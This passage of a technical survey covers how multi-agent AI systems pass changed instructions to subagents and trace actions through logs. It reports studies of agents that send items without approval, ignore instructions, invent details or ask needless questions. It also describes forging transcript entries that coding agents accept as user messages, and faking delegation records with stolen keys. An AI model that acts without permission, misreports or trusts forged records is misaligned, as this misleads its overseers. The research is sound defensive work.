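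Ordinary cancellation let more obsolete output through, with 170 tokens from abandoned runs reaching the application in 18 trials. In one test, the replacement had to wait 3.2 seconds for the old work to reach a stopping point. When the researchers replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes in the coding agent's records, ordinary cancellation let through 40,499 obsolete tokens, and only three of the nine final versions produced any output. With RETIRE, no obsolete tokens got through and all nine made progress. The checks slowed normal text generation by about 1%.

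RETIRE controls what a model's server releases, but it leaves external actions to the harness. If a request to send an invoice has already left the server, the sending tool would need its own check, such as comparing the request's revision number with the current one and refusing if they differ. This would stop the disputed invoice, but it would also hold up the other 11, which revision 2 didn't change. Giving each invoice its own revision number would avoid that but require more bookkeeping. A matching number also doesn't show that the brief is faithful to the instruction.

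Letting a mandate expire is slower, but it works even when the orchestrator can't reach the subagent. If each mandate lasts ten minutes, a stale one remains valid for at most ten minutes after the orchestrator stops renewing it, and for about five on average. A two-hour job would need 11 renewals. The tools have to enforce the deadline, which they can do if it is part of a signed token. Expiry doesn't help if the orchestrator renews mandates without checking for a new revision.

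A sensible system would probably combine several of these designs. It can use a message to give the subagent its next steps, a revision number to block any action the subagent takes before reading the message, and expiry to cover cases where a tool can't reach the current record.

### Updating a subagent without restarting it

Porchestra, Feng and colleagues' system, has a revise_task action that changes a subagent's instructions partway through a run. The orchestrator starts each subagent with a goal, some context, a set of tools and a limit on steps. If the subagent runs into trouble, it can pause and request a change, giving its status and supporting evidence. The orchestrator can then change any of the four settings. Porchestra records the change in the subagent's history, and the same subagent continues with everything it had already found.

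In one example, a subagent had booked an event and emailed the guest, and the user wanted a cab only if the guest confirmed within three minutes. As new emails kept arriving, the subagent asked the orchestrator about them three times. After the third revision, it found the guest's confirmation and booked the cab. In a comparison run with *AOrchestra*, which replaces subagents only after they finish, two successive subagents concluded that no confirmation had come.

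On GAIA2, a benchmark in which messages and events arrive while the agent works, Porchestra completed 55.5% of tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the subagent, compared with 44.5% for the best alternative, a single agent. In a separate test, removing the orchestrator's ability to revise the task lowered the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, a larger drop than removing its ability to change context, tools or step limits.

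But revise_task works only on a paused subagent, and normally the subagent decides when to pause. At 10:05 our orchestrator would have revision 2 but couldn't deliver it until the subagent asked for help or finished. The subagent has little reason to ask, because its brief is clear and its tools work.

When Feng and colleagues took tools away from subagents at random, the subagents' own requests led to recovery 92% of the time, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. This was their fastest result, but it doesn't cover an instruction changed mid-task, because a subagent sees an error when a tool is missing but not when an invoice is withdrawn.

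They also tried having the orchestrator step in every 5, 10 or 20 steps, which would deliver revision 2 whether or not the subagent asked for it. More frequent intervention shortened the delay but cost more, and it could lower overall success by interrupting the work. Much of that cost comes from calling a model each time. The harness could instead compare revision numbers after every step, at almost no cost, and call the orchestrator only when they differed.

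### How well agents adapt when told

Benchmarks of changed instructions mostly test a single agent that receives the change directly. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) builds InterruptBench from 165 web tasks and tests six models on it. In each task, a simulated user adds, corrects or withdraws a detail partway through, usually 60% of the way into the original run.

Most models scored near zero when the user's correction to a mistake in the request never reached them. This is largely because the researchers kept only corrections that changed the right answer, but it shows what to expect from a subagent that nobody updates. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, passed 50% within about 15 actions of receiving the correction. Across all kinds of change, most of the improvement came in the first ten actions. None of the changes undid work the agent had already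 done, so the benchmark doesn't test one of the harder parts of handling a changed instruction.

DynaRev, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), tests newer models on 181 web tasks. It delivers each change when the agent reaches a certain stage, such as seeing the first search results, instead of after a fixed share of the run. Some changes are conditional, for example allowing overnight flights only if daytime ones cost at least $150 more. Success rates ranged from 28.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 43.1% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

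Changing instructions midway doesn't explain all of these failures, because the tasks are hard even when the instructions don't change. The researchers gave the models 30 of the tasks both ways, with every requirement stated at the start or with some added later. Scores were higher with the late additions in 32% of comparisons, lower in 28% and the same in 40%.

A good first reaction was also a weak sign of success. Agents reacted appropriately right after 67% to 69% of changes, but even in those cases they met only 59% to 72% of the new requirements by the end. So an orchestrator still has to check the finished batch after its subagent acknowledges revision 2.

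*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), which has nearly the same title as the InterruptBench paper, introduces a benchmark that treats the user's intent as a set of goals. Its test cases include a withdrawn goal only if following it would change the grade. This rule would also be useful in a test of delegation, which could adopt it but would also need to measure whether the orchestrator passes the change on. InterruptBench and DynaRev can't measure this because the agent doing the work receives the user's messages directly.

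### What to do with finished work

Suppose the subagent has drafted all 12 invoices and a cover sheet with their total when revision 2 arrives at 10:40, affecting one invoice. Starting again would waste 11 good drafts, but carrying on would leave the total wrong. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, proposes deciding for each finished result whether to keep, patch or discard it.

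The method requires the agent to record which parts of the instruction it used for each result, and which earlier results went into it. For a result n, the rule is

keep n ⟺ prov(n) ∩ supp(δ) = ∅, and the agent keeps every result that n was built from

where prov(n) is the set of constraints the agent used for n, and supp(δ) is the set that the change δ added, removed or replaced. Anything that fails this test needs a patch or has to go. Here the subagent keeps 11 drafts, discards the disputed one and patches the cover sheet by taking one line off the total.

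The cover sheet shows why the agent can't judge each result in isolation. The instruction for the sheet, to list the drafts and add them up, hasn't changed, but one of the drafts has gone. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule based only on a result's own constraint can always both avoid stale results and minimize work.

On 1,080 simulated travel-planning cases, the keep, patch or discard method had a mean cost of 67.95 in the benchmark's own units, 43% less than the 119.15 for restarting. Both methods gave a correct answer in every case. Keeping everything gave a correct answer in 67% of cases, and ignoring the change never did.

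Those figures come from code that was given the exact change. When GPT-4o used the user's message to judge each result separately, it achieved only 44% of the possible savings. When it only classified the change once and code worked out the consequences, it achieved 90%, even with indirectly worded messages. The models are old, and newer ones may judge individual results better, but letting code follow the dependencies still seems sensible.

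The agent also needs a clear statement of what remains to be done. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared six ways of handling a changed instruction, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. One of these, "rewrite", combines the original instruction and all changes into a single instruction.

| Strategy | Requirements met | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, adding the new message | 64.7% | 50.3 |
| Continue, with a rewrite | 71.8% | 44.9 |
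| Clear the history | 64.8% | 53.6 |
| Clear the history, with a rewrite | 66.3% | 52.8 |
| Clear the history and reset the browser | 58.6% | 59.7 |
| Clear and reset, with a rewrite | 52.5% | 61.5 |

Chowdhury found a larger benefit from clearing the history. In 120 cases with GPT-5, agents that kept their work and their full message history passed 11% of the time, no better than after a restart. Agents that kept their work but had the history replaced with a short summary of what was done and what remained passed 52% of the time. The two studies' results differ on the history, and each used only one model for this test, but both support keeping the work and restating the task.

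So at 10:05 the orchestrator should probably send the full current instruction, not just "drop the disputed invoice". As in any brief, it should quote the approval condition and name the manager as the source.

### Actions that nobody can take back

Chowdhury's method doesn't cover tool calls still in progress or actions whose effects remain after their result is discarded. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions by what it takes to reverse them. Reading a vendor record changes nothing. The subagent can delete a draft, but once it has sent an invoice, it can only send a correction. A settled payment may be impossible to reverse.

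One method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and can't be exactly undone, returns to the point just before it, and makes a new plan from there. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, it matched the quality of a full restart and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

The method can still undo too much. Suppose the manager had approved all 12 invoices, the subagent had sent them, and the manager then withdrew the third. As written, the method would issue corrections for the third invoice and the nine after it, although those nine were fine. Chowdhury's record of dependencies would identify the one that needs correcting. The method also ignores conflicts that are easy to undo, so it would leave an unsent draft of the disputed invoice in the folder unless the new plan removed it.

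Zhai and colleagues also point out that better planning can't undo an irreversible action, and recommend leaving such steps until late in the job. The manager's approval condition does this for the invoices. If the subagent has received it and follows it, a revision that arrives 40 minutes late results in only one unwanted draft and a wrong total on a cover sheet.

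## Whether a subagent can notice and report a bad mandate

Each design for delivering a change depends on the orchestrator, the harness or a tool. If all three miss the change, only the subagent can still stop a wrong action. It would have to notice that something doesn't fit, work out which version of the instruction is current, and tell someone instead of guessing.

A subagent may notice a bad mandate but fail to identify the error or report it. Suppose the orchestrator tells a subagent to draft 12 invoices but attaches a list of only 11. The subagent may notice the mismatch but be unable to tell whether the number or the list is out of date. Or it may correctly conclude that the list is newer and draft 11 invoices without mentioning the mismatch. The drafts are then right, but the orchestrator still has the old count and may use it in the next brief.

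The chance that a subagent detects and reports a bad mandate is

v · n · r

where v is the chance that the subagent can see anything that conflicts with the bad instruction, n is the chance that it notices the conflict, and r is the chance that it reports what it noticed. A better model or prompt can raise n and r. But v depends mostly on what the subagent receives and what its tools let it look up.

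### A brief with nothing to compare it with

"Process the 12 vendor invoices by Friday" is fluent and doesn't contradict itself. Suppose two managers at different companies use the same system. One sends revision 1, with its approval condition, and the other wants 12 invoices sent as soon as they are ready. If both orchestrators write this same line, their subagents receive identical input and will behave the same way, apart from chance. Sending the invoices would disobey the first manager, and holding them would delay the second manager's work. A more capable model can't avoid this, because nothing in its context shows which manager it is working for.

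Capability still helps with guessing. A model that knows how finance departments work may suspect that somebody has to approve the invoices. It should then ask if

p · L > c

where p is the chance that the brief has lost a condition, L is the cost of acting without it, and c is the cost of asking. A subagent may also come across evidence while it works, such as a vendor record marked "disputed". How much it can find depends on its files and tools.

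The blocker experiments by Sun, Wang and colleagues fit this account, because the same models that mostly missed the blocker in damaged handoffs nearly always recognised it in repaired ones.

### When an old note and a new one are both visible

A forked subagent, by contrast, may inherit both the old and new versions of an instruction. Hu and Ramachandran tested how well models handle this. In one of their tasks, a model reads a list of expenses and picks the largest category. Groceries come to $70 and dining to $115. The parent had noted earlier that groceries were highest, which was true until later dining entries arrived.

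Every subagent gets the list, which is always enough to work out the answer. A curated handoff adds the correct note, "Dining leads", and full inheritance also adds between 1 and 32 copies of the old note. Hu and Ramachandran measure stale reliance, the share of answers that match the old note, and the net effect of inheriting everything:

Δ(d) = accuracy with full inheritance and d old copies − accuracy with a fresh start

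A negative Δ means the subagent would have done better with no inherited notes. All the models are from the Qwen3 family, and the table shows results for 32 copies of the old note.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy, fresh start | Net effect of full inheritance | Stale reliance, both notes present | Stale reliance, old note only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | 0 points | 45% | 69% |
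| 1.7 billion | 66% | −19 points | 51% | 97% |
| 4 billion | 82% | +15 points | 3% | 90% |
| 8 billion | 85% | +13 points | 2% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 80% | +20 points | 0% | not tested |

The "danger band" of the title is the dip at 1.7 billion parameters. The model of that size gained 31 points from the correct note and lost 50 from the old ones. The smallest model gained and lost about 30, so its net change was near zero even though the old note still lowered its score. The 4B and 8B models lost only two or three points.

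The larger models did well because they could compare the two notes. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the correct note, the 4B and 8B models followed the old one 90% and 94% of the time, and their accuracy fell to 10% and 6%. They still had the full list, which they could usually add up correctly when there were no notes. A subagent with only a stale brief is in much the same position, except that it usually has no list from which to work out the right instruction, since vendor records, for example, don't show what the manager decided at ten o'clock.

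The length of the context didn't cause the harm to the 1.7B model, since neutral filler of the same length did no damage. Moving the old notes from the end of the inherited text to the start turned a 15-point loss into a 14-point gain. Letting the model reason before answering made no real difference.

The pattern also appeared when a parent model wrote the notes itself. In that case, one full but outdated note lowered the 1.7B model's score by 17 points, while a brief remark without the running totals caused no net drop. The 4B and 8B models showed no significant loss.

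The band is less clear in other models and tasks. The old notes mostly didn't affect the 8B Llama model, but it lost 14 points on a harder version of the expenses task. On two existing question-answering datasets, inheritance didn't significantly harm any Qwen3 model.

Curated handoffs had the highest average accuracy on the made-up tasks, at 94.8%, compared with 73.7% for full inheritance and 71.5% for a fresh start. But the researchers knew which note to leave out, whereas an orchestrator that hasn't read revision 2 would pass on revision 1 as the useful note. If every note had a revision number, code could at least identify the newest one.

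This benchmark tests only small models, and it uses superseded conclusions rather than superseded instructions. The test without the correct note used 32 copies of the old one, whereas a brief would normally give an instruction once. Frontier models may be less likely to accept an old note when the correct one is missing, although the results from 0.6B to 8B show no such trend. The models had to choose from a fixed list of answers, so the benchmark can't show whether they would have reported the conflict.

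### Problems the orchestrator never hears about

Stojanovska and colleagues tested delegation on web searches for simple facts, such as the release years of five books. The orchestrator couldn't search, so it wrote a question for each subagent and received only that subagent's final answer. The four models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now fairly old.

Orchestrators often added details that the user hadn't given. GPT-5 usually got these details right for books published before its training data ended, but for newer books it specified the correct kind of work, such as a novel or a song, only 4% to 6% of the time. In one case, the user wanted the release year of a 2026 novel called *The Night We Met*, and GPT-5 asked its subagent about a song of that name. The subagent correctly gave the song's release year, 2015, and had no reason to object to the brief.

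In the case where the orchestrator mistook a book for a film, the subagent did have a reason to object, because the correct book appeared in its search results three times. It guessed 1913 anyway, and the orchestrator gave that to the user as the answer.

Subagents also ran into websites that refused access. A single agent sees the error and can try another site, but an orchestrator learns of it only if the subagent reports it. Single agents answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% when the orchestrator had to delegate and 52% when delegation was optional. Unreported errors probably don't explain the whole gap, because delegation lowered accuracy on recent facts in general, from 75% to about 65%.

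The researchers then told subagents to report pages they couldn't open, and tested this on questions about economic growth. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 35% to 44% with forced delegation and from 43% to 51% with optional delegation, still far below the 89% it scored as a single agent. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell by eight or nine points in both set-ups. Each figure comes from only 30 prompts, so chance could explain much of these differences.

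An orchestrator also has to use what a subagent tells it. One subagent correctly reported that a novel came out in 2016, but the orchestrator believed it was 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators rarely rejected correct answers outright, but they delegated the same task again after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% about recent ones. An orchestrator might likewise respond to an objection about the invoice count by starting another subagent with the same brief.

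### Ways to raise a problem

The simplest channel is a signal that returns control to the orchestrator. *ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for operating Android phones in which a large model, GPT-6.1 Sol, divides a task into subgoals and gives each one a completion condition. A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, then chooses one action at a time from a list. Instead of an action, it can return DONE if it has met the condition or BREAK if it can't continue reliably. After a BREAK, the large model looks at the screen and the history and can change the plan. Ordinary code also interrupts the small model if it keeps returning to the same screen or takes 12 actions on one subgoal.

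Over 348 runs, the large model stepped in to help the small one 414 times, 296 of them after a BREAK and 118 after the code interrupted. The system completed 96.3% of tasks. When Zhang ended each run at its first interruption, success fell to 60.3%. This change removed both kinds of help, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of BREAK alone.

A model may not use the signal even when it is available. In the same role, Luna returned BREAK an average of 0.85 times per task, and Qwen3.5-9B returned it 0.02 times.

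BREAK also works best when a subagent is visibly stuck. A subagent with a clear but outdated brief isn't stuck, so it would finish the work and return DONE. ScopeAct has a separate review for this, in which the large model compares the result with the person's original instruction once all the subgoals are complete. Without the review, success fell to 74.4%. A similar review could reveal that the subagent had drafted too many invoices, but it would come too late if the subagent had already sent them.

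A subagent can also ask a question before it acts. An orchestrator can encourage this by adding a rule to the brief, such as "stop and ask if the count differs from the attached list". The question has to be specific enough to produce a useful answer, and Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting didn't achieve this. The models either asked about every request or asked vague questions. The researchers instead train a model with a reward based on how much the reply helps:

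gain = log P(y | x, reply) − log P(y | x)

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the correct answer, and a separate, fixed model estimates the probabilities. "Has the finance manager approved these invoices?" would get a higher reward than "Is there anything else I should know?" if its answer did more to settle what to do. A second reward trains the model when to ask, using labels that mark which requests are ambiguous.

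This training assumes that whoever replies has the answer, but an orchestrator may not. If compaction has removed the approval condition from its context, it may mistakenly tell the subagent that no approval is needed. The question has to go to the manager, or at least be checked against a stored copy of the manager's message.

Reading the mandate back has the same weakness. Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's clearance so that the controller can catch a misunderstanding. A subagent could write, "I will draft 12 invoices and send each one when it is finished." This would help if the orchestrator had meant "process" in the narrower sense. But an orchestrator with the wrong count would find that the statement matches its own brief, whereas the manager would spot both mistakes immediately.

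In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) propose something close to a read-back. Before a consequential or vague task starts, a dry run would show the user the whole workflow so that the user could correct it. They didn't test the idea, and none of the studies here measures read-back between a subagent and an orchestrator.

### How often agents ask, and how often they ask needlessly

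Most available measurements are of an agent asking a user. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gives coding agents instructions for running software systems and varies how much the instructions leave out. Agents asked more often as the instructions became less specific about the target of the work, but vaguer intent had a less consistent effect. Claude Code with a Haiku model asked in 30.2%, 33.9% and 63.1% of runs at the first three levels of vagueness, then in 49.6% at the vaguest.

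How often the model asked questions also depended on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked about three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. The researchers suspect this is because Codex seems to offer asking the user as an explicit action. If they are right, developers could get subagents to ask more often by giving them a tool for it.

Models can ask too much as well as too little. In *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, a judge model examined the runs in which agents asked something. It found unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. Across all models, agents asked for too little in 26% of these runs, and in 48% of those where they then failed the task.

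A benchmark can measure false alarms only if it includes cases where asking is the wrong choice. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks in which an agent should hold back with similar tasks in which it should act, so an agent can't do well by always stopping. Its review of earlier work mentions a benchmark in which agents tended to make up missing details for a tool call instead of asking. An orchestrator could easily miss this, because an invented detail, such as a due date, looks the same as a real one.

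False alarms matter more if bad briefs are rare. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 20 of every 1,000 briefs are bad, and that subagents query 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. The manager would receive 16 useful questions and 49 unnecessary ones, and might well start approving everything without reading it. Asking only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an invoice, would cut the number of questions and keep the most valuable ones.

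### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It uses "principals" for everyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to, including the companies that build products on Claude (operators) and the users of those products. A party counts as an operator or user because of its role, whether or not it is human, so an orchestrator that briefs a Claude subagent acts as its operator or user. The subagent would therefore normally follow a reasonable brief without proof that a person wrote it.

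If an agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, and check it against other information when the stakes are high. For example, if the orchestrator's brief included "the manager has approved the batch", the subagent should look for some record of that approval before sending anything.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but they list unnecessary check-ins during simple tasks as a fault. On long tasks, they advise Claude to keep working where it can while it waits for an answer, and to be most willing to pause just before an action it can't undo. A subagent that doubts its mandate could follow this advice by drafting all the invoices, sending none, and asking whether the manager has approved them.

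OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Text in tool results and quoted documents has no authority by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the chain as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. A brief's rank therefore seems to depend on how the developer delivers it. For example, "process the 12 vendor invoices" is an instruction in a user message but only information in a tool result.

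Both companies' rules help a subagent decide whom to obey, but they don't help it check whether an orchestrator with the right role has restated the manager's words correctly. A valid signature on the brief doesn't help with this either. The documents also describe intended behaviour, so they aren't evidence of what models do when they doubt a brief.

### What users notice

If no agent raises the problem, the person may still discover it. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, and used a model to find complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. They found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In 13.0% of these, the agent had ignored an explicit instruction. The only more common complaint, at 15.4%, was that agents kept running without making progress.

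The 13.0% is a share of reported failures, not of all tasks. People rarely post to say that an agent followed their instructions, and many of the posts came from coding communities. The model that sorted the posts was usually right when it identified a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures in a check against human annotators. Users usually can't tell whether the agent that broke an instruction had ever received it, so the posts don't show how many violations began with a bad brief.

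The share of complaints that were about agents departing from instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months. Agents may have become better at following instructions, but other complaints also became more common, which alone would lower this share.

Users complained more about agents that took consequential actions without asking (4.2% of failures) than about agents that asked when they should have proceeded (1.2%). Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated needless questions as one of the least serious failures. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, and how often they had experienced it was almost unrelated to how often it came up on Reddit.

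The survey participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. They rated acting without permission, among other failures, as both serious and hard to notice. A manager who reads "All 12 vendor invoices processed" may not learn that the invoices have been sent until a vendor replies.

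## Logs that let an investigator trace an instruction

When the vendor replies, the manager will want to know how the invoices went out unapproved. By then the subagent that sent them has probably stopped running, and the orchestrator may have compacted away the history that would explain it. An investigator needs a log showing which version of the instruction the subagent was carrying when it acted.

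To answer it, the log has to contain:

- the principal's exact text, with a revision number
- each brief as the orchestrator sent it
- a link from every text to the texts its writer was working from
- any context a subagent inherited, and any messages it received later
- every compaction, with the summary that replaced the history
- the time and order of events
- each action, linked to the model call that produced it

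For the invoices, the log might look like this. Here the manager's ten o'clock message only removes an invoice, and both subagents start fresh.

| Entry | Time | Event | Text | Made from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00 | Manager issues revision 1 | "prepare the 12 approved vendor invoices by Friday; issue nothing before I approve" | – |
| 2 | 9:30 | Orchestrator briefs subagent A | "process the 12 vendor invoices by Friday" | 1 |
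| 3 | 10:00 | Manager issues revision 2 | "leave out the disputed invoice; the rest stands" | 1 |
| 4 | 10:05 | Orchestrator reads revision 2 | – | 3 |
| 5 | 10:20 | Subagent A drafts the disputed invoice | – | 2 |
| 6 | 11:30 | Harness compacts the orchestrator's history | "11 vendor invoices due Friday; drafts nearly ready to send" | 1, 3 |
| 7 | 12:00 | Orchestrator briefs subagent B | "Send the 11 vendor invoices when the drafts are ready" | 6 |
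| 8 | 12:10 | Subagent B sends 11 invoices | – | 7 |

### Querying the record

The investigator starts at an action and follows the last column back to the manager's messages. Let r(a) be the newest revision on that path, and c(t) the newest revision the manager had issued by time t. An action a at time t came from a stale mandate if

r(a) < c(t)

Entry 5 leads back through entry 2 to revision 1, but revision 2 was in force at 10:20, so subagent A's mandate was stale. Entry 4 shows that the orchestrator had had information about the change for 15 minutes without passing it on, which narrows down the cause.

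Entry 8 passes this test, although the action it records broke the manager's instruction. Its path runs through entries 7 and 6 to both revisions, so r(a) is 2, which was current. To find the fault, the investigator must read the texts along the path. The approval condition is in entry 1 but not in entry 6 or later entries, so the compaction lost it. If the log had left out the compaction, entry 7 would seem to come straight from the manager's messages, and the investigator would blame the way the orchestrator writes briefs.

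The log can show where the condition disappeared, but often not why. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can, in general, faithfully reconstruct an agent's reasoning from its saved state.

### What a hash can show

A content hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text. With a standard function such as SHA-256, the same text always gives the same hash, and two different texts practically never share one. If the harness logs the hash of each brief when sending it, an investigator can later check that nobody has edited the stored copy. A second hash, taken when the brief arrives, can confirm that the subagent received exactly what the orchestrator sent.

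Hashes that differ are much less informative. Adding a space to the end of revision 1 changes its hash as completely as replacing "prepare" with "issue" does. Orchestrators nearly always reword the instruction, so a brief and the revision it was based on will nearly always have different hashes. If the log keeps only hashes, an investigator can't tell whether the meaning changed too.

### The record in W3C PROV

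*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards body W3C, defines a general vocabulary for recording where things came from. It distinguishes entities (such as texts), activities (which take time and use or produce entities) and agents (people, organisations or software with some responsibility for what happens).

Most of the invoice record fits PROV. The manager's messages and the briefs are entities, and writing a brief is an activity that uses one text and generates another. PROV has a "revision" relation for revision 2 and a "quotation" relation for a brief that copies the manager's words. It has no specific relation for a restatement, so a developer would use a plain derivation or define a new subtype. A mandate can be a "plan", which PROV attaches to the link between an agent and an activity. The revision number would be an application-specific attribute, as the version number is in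 W3C's example.

PROV also separates using a text from deriving something from it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas, so the painter used the paint but the painting doesn't derive from it. Similarly, an orchestrator may have revision 2 in its context window and still copy the number 12 from an old plan. A harness can automatically log what was in the window, but deciding which text the brief came from takes judgement. If the links record only what was available, r(a) is the newest revision that could have influenced the action, and the mandate may be older.

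Withdrawn instructions are harder to record because PROV requires every use of an entity to come before its invalidation. If a log marks revision 1 as invalidated at 10:00, recording that the 11:30 compaction used it would break that rule. One solution is to make the text of revision 1 and its period in force separate entities. Only the period is then invalidated at 10:00, so the text can still be used at 11:30.

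### The record in OpenTelemetry

PROV describes history in general. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, standardises the records that software emits while it runs. Its basic unit is the span, which records one timed step, and parent links join spans into a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the fields for AI agents. The table compares PROV with the spring 2026 conventions for creating and invoking an agent.

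| What the log needs | PROV | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's revision number | Application-specific attribute | No standard field |
| Replacement of revision 1 | Revision and invalidation | No standard field |
| Text of a brief | Entity | Input messages, off by default |
| Source of a brief | Derivation or quotation | Parent span, which links steps and not texts |
| Inherited context | Use of an entity | Input messages, without a label marking it as inherited |
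| Compaction | Activity | No standard operation name, but custom names allowed |
| Action | Activity, with times | Span for a tool call |

The "agent version" field in the conventions holds the version of the agent's software, so an investigator could not tell from a value like "2.0" which of the manager's messages the agent was following.

OpenTelemetry makes recording input messages and system instructions opt-in, so a default trace would show that the orchestrator invoked a subagent at 9:30, which model it used and how many tokens, but not the brief. OpenTelemetry also lets recording tools filter or shorten messages. If a tool cut off the end of a brief, the log could wrongly suggest that the orchestrator had left out the approval condition.

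The conventions are still changing. *The Two-Ledger Model* (November 2026), a paper on tracking what agents spend, reports that the conventions now have their own repository and cover whole workflows, but still have the status "Development". A developer could add custom fields for each brief's revision number and source, but other companies' tools couldn't interpret those fields. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of agent traces, names the lack of a shared format as a central open problem.

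Separate logs also make tracing harder. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system whose five agents each write their own log, so following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. Passing a trace identifier with each message would make the logs easier to join.

### One log, two explanations

A trace identifier doesn't establish which person's task an action belonged to. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that ordinary logs can leave this ambiguous. In their example, one agent works on two delegated tasks at once and takes six actions in Google Drive, Slack and Confluence, spread over two traces. Each trace could be one task, or all the Drive actions could belong to one task and the rest to the other, and both explanations fit the log exactly.

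If no field in the log depends on which delegation each event belongs to, different assignments of events to delegations produce the same log, and no later analysis can recover the true one. Software therefore has to record the delegation with each event when the action happens.

Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway between agents and their tools. The gateway ties each delegation's identifier to an authenticated person or service and records any earlier delegation it came from. If an action arrives without this information, the gateway marks it "unbound/unknown", so nobody mistakes a gap in the log for an action that no one delegated.

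Mishra and Sharad tested the idea on simulated workflows. In one workflow, the actions of a typical delegation were scattered over 35 unconnected groups of events, and in another over 55. In a third, the actions stayed together. They chose the settings to stress the methods, so these figures don't describe ordinary companies. The gateway doesn't record actions that bypass it.

### When the log crosses company lines

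Suppose the manager's company leaves the sending to an agent run by a billing firm, and the firm later produces a record as evidence that the company's orchestrator ordered it. The manager needs to know whether that record is genuine. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) compares three designs for such records. In each, the software hosting the agent holds the signing key, and the model has no access to it.

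In a signed linked list, each record includes a hash of its parent's record:

prev_hash = SHA256(parent record)

The company running the child agent signs the result. Altering or removing an earlier record then breaks the hash in the next one. A Merkle chain replaces the parent's hash with one hash built from all the records so far, which can make it possible to prove that a single ancestor belongs to the chain without showing the rest. In a co-signed graph, both companies sign the same statement τ, which contains the hash of the parent's record and the contents of the child's:

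σ = (Sig_parent(τ), Sig_child(τ))

All three designs detect tampering as long as the keys stay secret. They differ when a thief steals the billing firm's key:

| Keys stolen | False record | Linked list | Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's | Claims that another company delegated the job | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Child's | Rewrites later steps inside the child's own company | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
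| Both | Claims a delegation between the two companies | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

With the linked list or the Merkle chain, the thief can pick any parent record they can see, calculate the correct hash and sign with the stolen key, because neither design requires anything from the parent company. The co-signed graph requires the parent company's signature on that specific delegation, which the thief can't produce.

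The main drawback of co-signing is that the parent company's signing service has to be online at every handoff between companies. If it rejects the request or doesn't answer, the delegation fails. Co-signing adds little time. In a live test with 30 tasks per design, tasks averaged 813 milliseconds with co-signing and 771 with no evidence. The linked list averaged 826, although it does less work than co-signing, so much of the difference is probably ordinary variation in the model's response time.

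Liu and Yu also gave their verifiers 27,000 altered records, and the verifiers rejected every one. This test checks that the code handles a fixed list of attacks as its design requires, but it doesn't measure how the system would fare against new ones. The prototype also formats its records in its own way before hashing them, and a hash depends on the exact bytes, so another company's software would have to copy that formatting to get matching hashes.

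Both companies could still sign "process the 12 vendor invoices by Friday", and every check would pass. (Delegation tokens, which record permission before the work starts, are a separate tool.)

### Labels an agent can't vouch for

A signature also can't correct an entry that was false when the software signed it. Entry 1 in the invoice log depends on a label identifying the manager as the sender, and in current coding agents such labels can be weak evidence.

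*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which reload the transcript when they resume a saved session. All three accepted a forged entry in that transcript as a message from the user. Someone who can edit the file could therefore add "approved, go ahead", and both the agent and a later investigator would see what looked like the manager's approval. The experiments tested whether a protection exists and did not measure how often real attackers get past it.

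Li and colleagues trace the problem to agents keeping their own records. Operating systems have long had audit trails that the audited program can't change, but the agents in their study have no built-in equivalent. The three tools also accepted the time from whatever tool reported it. In the invoice case, a clock that was 25 minutes slow could make subagent A's work on the disputed invoice appear to predate revision 2.

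A separate service should write the log as messages pass through it, and agents should have no way to alter past entries. That service, not the model, should fill in the sender, the revision number and the order of events. Mishra and Sharad make the same distinction in their gateway, which treats anything an agent adds to the log as an untrusted hint.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A complete log may run to thousands of entries, and an investigator still has to find the one that caused the failure. Researchers call this task failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive error, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have let the run succeed.

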